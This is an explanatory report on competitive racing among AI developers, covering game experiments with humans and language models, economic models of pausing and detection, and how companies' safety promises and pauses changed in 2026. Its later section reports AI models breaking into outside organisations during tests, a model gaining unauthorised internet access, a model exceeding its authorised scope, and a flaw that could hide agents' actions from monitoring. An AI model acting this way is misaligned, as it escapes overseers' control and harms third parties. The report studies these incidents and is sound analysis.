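At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% version faced a 30% risk.

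In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Racing therefore leaves both players worse off only in the two riskier versions. Even in those, each player has an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. At 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe will win the race with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected score of about 99 points.

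Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. Their choices in a gambling task before the race did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

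The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Participants in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but the lower risk may not be the reason. South Africans made up 69% of this group, compared with 23% in the 60% version, and an analysis that controlled for nationality and other characteristics found no statistically significant difference between versions in how often people chose Unsafe.

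In exploratory analysis, where researchers look for patterns they had not predicted, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

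The rules of the game could also produce the effect even if players weren't afraid of falling behind. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and earn more in each round without risk. Real developers may be in a similar position if a failing company has little left to lose. The experiment doesn't show whether players chose Unsafe because they feared falling behind or because they had noticed that a losing player earned more by choosing it.

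The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tests whether competition makes people accept danger to themselves, but not to everyone else. It shows that people hurry when a rival does, as the models predict, but a game between two strangers for a few pounds is weak evidence of how company boards would behave.

### Language models playing the race

In an economy run largely by AI, the players might be AI systems. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the rate of choosing Unsafe was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The people in the earlier experiment chose it 56% of the time.

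The averages combine different ways of playing. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk (10%) and almost never at the highest (90%). Two players deciding together would make the same choices, because always choosing Unsafe leaves a pair slightly better off at the lowest risk and far worse off at the highest. A model playing a copy of itself has an advantage here because its rival is likely to reason the same way. Companies that used different models, or gave the same model different instructions, might not have this advantage.

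Instructions strongly affected the models' choices. The researchers told some models that they were playing as executives with a particular attitude to risk. Changing the description from most cautious to most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If real AI managers behaved like this, the safety of an AI-run company would depend heavily on its owners' instructions, and owners under competitive pressure might tell the system to hurry.

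It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Qwen also played differently when the story around the game changed, even though the rules stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story affected Qwen's choices only when P meant Safe.

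Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose or fell steadily with the number of players. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races can't show which economic models are right about whether more rivals are more dangerous.

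### How much depends on the assumptions

Developers in these models race because they gain from getting ahead of their rivals. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect the same in AI. A company with more users collects more data with which to improve its product, its own models can help it develop the next ones, and customers find it hard to switch once an assistant has adapted to their habits. But Askell and colleagues pointed out that late entrants can copy the leader's research.

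In Polborn's model, a single number sets how much being stronger raises a developer's chance of winning. If one of two developers is twice as strong as the other, it wins two thirds of the time when this number is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 4. If the number is so high that a slight lead almost guarantees winning, all developers drop all restrictions, even if they value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe.

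Sharing the prize helps more directly in the 2013 model, because a team that loses less when its rival wins has lower enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and to 1 if enmity falls to 0.2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a pledge by developers to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. In its model, developers benefit from joining in a wide range of circumstances, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They must also believe that the winner will keep its promise after it becomes enormously rich.

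The assumption that safety slows progress is only partly true, since some alignment work makes a product more useful. The 2013 model can allow for safety that slows a team less if its score is *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the speed it loses by choosing complete safety. The leader's safety is then Δ/(*ke*). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If safety didn't slow teams, the leader would choose complete safety however much the teams disliked each other.

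The models therefore apply best to safety work that brings a developer no commercial benefit, and poorly to its safety budget as a whole.

In the 2013 race, each team also chooses its safety level once and cannot change it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes do better by credibly committing to move slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. The participants in the experiment likewise responded to what their rival had just done, so caution can spread as well as haste. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two evenly matched developers that can change speed at any time. They may pause together while their capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety research, but race once the gap becomes too large.

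## Whether a developer can afford to slow down

Real developers can watch one another and change speed, so slowing down may set a company back less than it does in models of a one-off race. How much less depends on what the company can see of its rivals' work and how soon it can see it.

### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from not at all up to a fixed maximum speed. Safety research advances on its own at a steady rate below that maximum. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that level, there is a yearly chance, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Racing means developing at top speed throughout, and pacing means keeping level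 with safety research.

Suppose a year of top-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%, so each company's profit grows by 10% a year if both race. Safety research moves at half of top speed. The companies discount future profits by 15% a year, and the hazard is constant once capability passes the safe level.

If both companies pace, each company's profits grow by 5% a year without danger and are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 years of current profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard *h* reduces the value of future profits like extra discounting, so they are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *h*) years of current profit. Pacing together and racing together are worth the same when *h* is 5% a year. At 8%, racing together is worth 7.7 years of current profit, so both companies would rather pace together.

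Pacing together becomes stable, or an equilibrium, at the same 5% hazard. Below 5%, a promise to pace would not hold, because a company that races alone does at least as well as if both raced, as its rival can't go any faster. But racing also remains stable until the hazard reaches 15%, so between 5% and 15% the companies may still race even though both would do better by pacing together. A leader that drops to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 15 percentage points of profit growth a year and escapes the hazard only until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only when the hazard is above 15%.

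With these numbers, only racing is stable below 5%, both racing and pacing are stable between 5% and 15%, and only pacing is stable above 15%. The middle range resembles the stag hunt, since each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A company that slows down alone in this range may not lose much. In one of the paper's examples, near the top of the range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up ends with about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

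Fernández Domingos and Han find the same three zones in their racing game when they consider only players who always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. Only Unsafe is stable if the maximum risk of a setback is below about 52%, and only Safe is stable if it is above about 92%. The 60% and 90% versions of their experiment both fall in between, which may help explain why participants took risks about equally often in both.

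In the middle zone, companies can keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Each advances only as fast as safety research does, and if either speeds up, the other races from then on. The threat is credible because a company's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

Companies that are already ahead of safety research have a harder choice, because they remain exposed to the hazard while they wait for the research to catch up. At a hazard of 8%, two evenly matched companies will pause together if the wait is at most about 2.3 years and race if it is longer. At 20%, they will wait up to about 5.2 years. Companies that postpone an agreement to pause can therefore get so far ahead of the research that they no longer want one.

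Faster safety research makes AI safer and restraint cheaper. If the research moved at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. Neither company in the model can pay to speed it up, so the model covers only one part of alignment investment, the delay. The only disaster cost in the model is the companies' own lost profits. A company that also cared about harm to the public would be more willing to pace.

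### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* extends its analysis to companies that learn of each other's progress only at release, after a fixed lag. A company that breaks a promise to slow down can develop at full speed for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gains.

With the numbers above, companies can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about one year at a hazard of 6%, and up to about three years at 8%. Above 15%, they can sustain it with any lag, because each company would pace even without the threat. An outside evaluator who works inside a company and reports on its unreleased models would shorten the lag. The paper gives METR as an example of an organisation that could do this.

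This extension assumes that a model makes no money and poses no danger before release. If an unreleased model could escape or sabotage its developer's research, a hidden race could end in disaster before any rival knew about it.

### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the more drastic decision to stop permanently. In their model, each of two companies develops AI at full speed until it decides to stop. The danger comes from developing more capable AI, not from using existing AI, so it ends once both companies have stopped.

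Even with perfect information about each other, the companies would stop too late. Suppose progress affects profits as before, and the hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles every year. If the companies decided together, they would stop when the hazard reached 10% a year, because equal progress raises their profits by 10% a year. That happens after one year, with about a 7% chance of disaster by then. If they decided separately, each would continue until the hazard reached 30% a year, because its own progress raises its profit by 30% a year. They would stop after about 2.6 years, with about a 30% chance of disaster by then.

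If one company stopped after the first year, its rival would carry on alone. Once the hazard reaches 30%, neither company wants to continue alone, so each can stop and expect the other to follow. With good information, the race ends at that point but not earlier.

If companies could restart development after stopping, each could threaten to do so unless its rival stopped too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such threats could lead companies to stop sooner. A pause that a company can end may therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent halt.

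### Fast detection and trust

A company that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and stops too, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival would take long enough to notice, racing forever becomes stable even when each company knows the other is sensible, and disaster is then eventually certain.

Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is "crazy" and will never stop. A company that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. When companies doubt each other like this, better detection can at first make restraint harder.

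Suppose each company thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The hazard is 60% a year as long as either company is developing. A company's progress raises its own profit by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%, and both companies discount future profits by 30% a year. The table shows the value of each choice in years of current profit, calculated from these numbers with the paper's formulas.

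| Average time to detect a stop | 3.5 years | 18 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If a willing rival will stop on an agreed date** | | | |
| Stop on that date | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Continue until the rival's stop is confirmed | 2.32 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| **If a willing rival will stop only after seeing the company stop** | | | |
| Race forever | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Stop first | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

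When detection takes 3.5 years, stopping on the agreed date is slightly better than waiting for confirmation, because waiting that long is so dangerous. An agreement can hold, although racing forever is also stable.

When detection takes 18 months, each company does better to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped than to stop first. Both therefore race forever, and the agreement fails.

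When detection takes six months, stopping first is better than racing, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. Each company would still prefer the other to go first, which can cause delay, but there is at most about a 25% chance that two willing companies never stop.

In this example, better detection at first does harm if each company puts the chance of a willing rival between about 57% and 70%. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreement fails. The range depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In the paper's own example, where racing would bring disaster after about a year on average, it is only about 7% to 12%. An inspection scheme should therefore be fast enough to make a company willing to stop first. A scheme that only eventually reveals who kept the agreement may be worse than an even slower one.

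### How slowly developers would go together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by the economist Li Gan, estimates the difference between companies racing and deciding jointly. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They devote 5% to safety research and use the rest to serve customers.

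In Gan's model, having a capable AI and training a better one are both dangerous. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. A slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but is exposed to the danger at that level for longer. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value, and a company that advances faster is more likely to win it.

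| | Computing power spent on capability | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures for the race are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and makes the contest for the prize just intense enough to produce that behaviour. The other rows are results, but they depend on these inputs, which Gan describes as illustrative, not as estimates.

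The common rule is probably slower than anything real companies would agree to. In the model, each month of waiting reduces the final value by only 0.25%, and the companies earn nothing from customers along the way. A company with investors and data centres to pay for would want to finish sooner. The year's delay in the last row of the table is closer to what companies might accept, and it still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

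Most of the difference between racing and the common rule comes from the contest for the prize, at least under the main assumptions. If the prize stops rewarding speed, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction under the common rule.

The contest looks less important if the calculation removes the externality first. A company in the race counts only a third of the danger it adds, because its two rivals bear the rest. If each company counted all of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33% even with the contest in place. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total difference. The two causes strengthen each other, since a company that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize. On average over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference. If the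 chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality matters more.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four. This is consistent with the finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors make the race more dangerous, though Gan gives each new company its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed amount among them.

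### If one developer slows down alone

Suppose one of Gan's three companies cuts its spending on capability to the 0.06% that the common rule would set. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* emphasises that this reduction in risk is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, but one company in three could hardly be expected to achieve much more than a third.

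By the paper's payoff formula, the company that slows down this much loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, because it almost gives up the prize and the lower chance of catastrophe doesn't make up for that. If the company instead reduces its capability spending only from 50% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 19%, but its expected payoff falls by only about 2%, because it is more likely to survive to benefit from whatever it earns.

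A developer in this model can therefore slow down substantially without ending up worse off, but would end up worse off if it nearly halted. This depends on the assumed 75% danger, which makes any improvement in the odds of survival valuable. It also depends on the company being able to commit to its lower speed, since the figures assume that rivals adjust to that speed. The companies choose their spending once, so they can't make restraint conditional as Fudenberg and Koh's companies can. A voluntary pledge by all three to follow the common rule would therefore fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

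### Publishing research and auditing safety

Gan finds that open publication, in an ideal form, would remove the race without any limit on speed. If all three companies published their capability research as soon as it was done, they would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead. A company that did more research would advance the whole industry and share fully in the added danger. Each company would then face the same trade-off between speed and danger as under a common rule, and they would slow down to the same 69 months.

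In practice, companies would not publish all their research immediately. A company that published six months late would have a six-month head start, and one that kept some research private could still try to win the prize. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published research and race ahead.

Publishing research differs from disclosing how capable one's systems are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing everyone's capability could make the teams less careful, because each saw how close its rivals were. Ideal publication of research avoids this problem by making the rivals equally capable and keeping them that way.

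Gan also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the race continues. Audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety research. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing harder. That is a larger reduction than one company achieves by almost halting. With a common limit on speed as well, using the same share for safety would reduce the chance to 4%.

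The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. It also leaves out the possibility that audits might show rivals how far a company's unreleased models have advanced, which would shorten the lag that makes pacing fragile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. However, the accord doesn't require companies to make audit results public.

### How long a pause can last

Countries face a similar problem, and a leading country can delay somewhat without losing its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader with a six-month lead over a follower that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

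If both countries pause, each has to worry that the other will resume in secret. The longer the pause lasts, the less time there is to respond, because the stock of computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later can use more of it. In the main example, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but one that cheats after two years needs less than six months.

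As this time gets shorter, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, deterrence costs more than they gain from the agreement, so it no longer holds. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last about 32 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. Shared commitments to safety research let the agreement last about 25 months if each side can verify them.

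A follower is harder to deter when its computing power is closer to the leader's. If the two have equal computing power, the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

These durations are far shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a proposal for a US-China agreement. Gan's 19 months isn't a forecast, because it depends on assumed payoffs and monitoring costs. The mechanism is more reliable than the number, and it suggests that a long pause would need either inspections that keep getting cheaper or a limit on the growth of computing power.

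### What would decide between the models

The models have conflicting results on whether a high risk of catastrophe stops companies from racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough hazard makes pacing the only stable outcome for companies that start level with safety research. In Gan's model, companies race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. This is partly because he assumes the race and then works out how strong the competition must be to cause it. His model therefore can't show whether that much danger would stop a race.

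Knowing the size of the hazard would help to settle this, but estimates differ greatly. Spread evenly over 18 months, a 75% chance of catastrophe is a hazard of about 92% a year, and a 25% chance is about 19%. Both are above the 15% at which racing stopped being stable in the first example. Surveys of AI researchers cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. If all of that danger fell within the same 18 months, the hazard would be between 3% and 7% a year, a range that includes the 5% at which pacing became stable.

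These cutoffs also rise with the profits at stake. If equal progress doubled profits every year instead of raising them by 10%, companies would prefer to pace together only if the hazard exceeded about 35% a year. Companies in a boom might therefore accept a danger that would restrain them in a slow-growing market.

The case for pausing also depends on whether a pause reduces the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it does, because safety research catches up. Fudenberg and Koh consider the opposite case, in which existing systems remain just as dangerous after development stops. A company then weighs the profit from further progress against only the danger that progress would add. If the company discounts the future by 10% a year and the hazard is rising by 2 percentage points a year, then at a hazard of 2% it stops if its own progress raises profit by less than about 17% a year.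 At a hazard of 30%, it stops only if the gain is below 5%. Greater danger prolongs the race here because the company is less likely to survive to earn later profits, so it has less to lose. Evidence that safety research can make existing systems safer during a pause would therefore strengthen the case for pausing.

Developers also have to believe in the danger. Fudenberg and Koh cite a January 2026 discussion at the World Economic Forum. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said there that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit a stag hunt, but a company that doubted the danger could say the same to get its rivals to slow down.

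With better information about unreleased models, a developer could tell whether a rival was keeping its word, but not whether the rival would still keep it once its lead or profits were at risk. The developer could learn more about that from what the rival gave up to slow down when it had a lot to lose.

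## What AI companies have done under competition

Frontier developers have weakened some of their safety promises, but they have also slowed their own work, sometimes within the same year. A weakened promise supports the theory only if competition caused the change. Some companies said in writing that their rivals were a reason. In other cases, staff or journalists blamed competition, or outsiders inferred it from the timing. Even a company's own statement is imperfect evidence, because it may blame rivals for a decision it made for other reasons.

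### OpenAI's promises before 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike, who later took charge of alignment at Anthropic, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Fortune magazine reported the same month, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised 20%.

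Competition is a plausible but undocumented cause, because a chip can't serve customers or train the next product while it runs alignment experiments. The departures also followed a fight over the company's leadership, in which Sutskever had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The team may have lost influence for reasons that had little to do with rivals.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the computing power it promised would soon have been a small share of the company's total. If the company had 100 units in the first year and tripled its supply every year, a fixed 20 units would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth.

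In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers had days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Days later, OpenAI published a new testing policy that combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The policy is consistent with the company's explanation.

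The evidence that competition played a role is stronger in this case, because people close to the work cited it. It is less clear that safety suffered. If software can do in two days what used to take people two months, a company can finish testing sooner without making it less thorough. To judge whether that happened, outsiders would need to know what problems the longer tests caught and whether the shorter ones still catch them.

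### The clause about rivals

OpenAI also announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The new *Preparedness Framework* allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledges the change. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

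Competition is a documented cause of this clause, though the framework doesn't mention lost business. It says that a rival's system without safeguards makes the world more dangerous and limits how much good OpenAI's safeguards can do. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 out of 100 criminals who want help with a cyberattack, but all 90 can get the same help elsewhere, the safeguards prevent little harm.

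This reasoning works for misuse but not for misalignment, because a rival's poorly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's own model any less likely to break out of a test or sabotage the company's work. The clause still allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards against both malicious users and misaligned models for a whole area of capability.

If every developer adopted the same clause, their safeguards could fall to just above those of the least careful company. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. OpenAI's published accounts from August and September 2026 of its safeguards describe stricter measures and don't mention using the clause.

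Fortune also reported that, under the revision, OpenAI no longer has to test models for their ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI says it made the change because persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and that it deals with the problem through its rules for users and other research. Fewer required tests could speed up releases, but it is only an inference that competition caused the change.

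### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic adopted its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

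Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The policy describes a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

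This is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety promise. But Anthropic was anticipating a situation that, according to the policy, "has not yet arisen". In stag hunt terms, its motive was fear of what rivals would do.

In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost. It doubted that it could do the same for more capable models. One of its examples was protection against the world's most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND had judged such protection "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies.

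Anthropic gave two further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. American politics had also shifted towards growth and competitiveness. A company without rivals would have had the same trouble with tests, so competition was one documented cause among several.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing.

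| Anthropic's position | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has catastrophic risk contained | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
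| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The argument about competition concerns the situation in the bottom row. One careless rival is enough to create that situation, because the promise in the middle row applies only if all relevant competitors are careful. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

Conditional promises aren't necessarily worse than unconditional ones, because in a stag hunt they can be enough to make everyone careful. Anthropic's promises could work that way if rivals made matching ones and everyone could check them. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

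Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe is harder to assess. In Gan's model, a company that nearly halts while its rivals continue makes a catastrophe less likely. A lone pause could do harm only if the company contributes something the model leaves out, such as safety research that only a leading developer can do, or influence over governments. Anthropic may contribute both, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument for continuing.

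Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to how the promise had changed. One commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy presented itself as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated a condition about competitors from the start if it had intended one. This matters for future agreements because rivals have less reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw before it has to give anything up to keep it. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

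In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy didn't require it. The July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The policy's history also includes evidence that companies can copy one another's caution. Anthropic says its 2023 version encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. However, Anthropic is judging its own influence, and governments were asking for similar documents at the time. Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

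### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

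OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by having its attempts scored. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

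By 1 September 2026, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had restarted the large run and considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model two days later, but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which the company then closed off.

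This is modest evidence, based mainly on OpenAI's account, that a pause can make existing systems safer, which Fudenberg and Koh's case for pausing depends on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

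OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers dislike a model that goes beyond what they have allowed, so commercial self-interest may partly explain the decision.

Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported halting hacking tests by outside evaluators and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay while suggesting that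 the industry didn't need to slow down together.

The longest delay began in November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had raised its standards for alignment and security above what it could then meet, and it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller internal research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

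All of these companies slowed down despite competition, so a strict version of the theory, in which no company can ever do so, is false. Most of the cases fit a milder version. The August and September pauses followed failures that were embarrassing and potentially expensive for the developers, so they had a selfish reason to act. Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence that a company will slow down even when doing so hurts it, because no incident forced the delay. However, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before announcing it, so it could afford to wait more easily than most companies.

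### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

Employees of frontier AI companies described the competitive pressure in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. One published version listed 1,171 of them. By September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

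The letter warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The signatories chose to sign, and the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed. The letter is good evidence that senior staff believe slowing down alone would hurt a company, but not good evidence that they are right. In a stag hunt, that belief can be enough to keep a company racing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government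 got involved.

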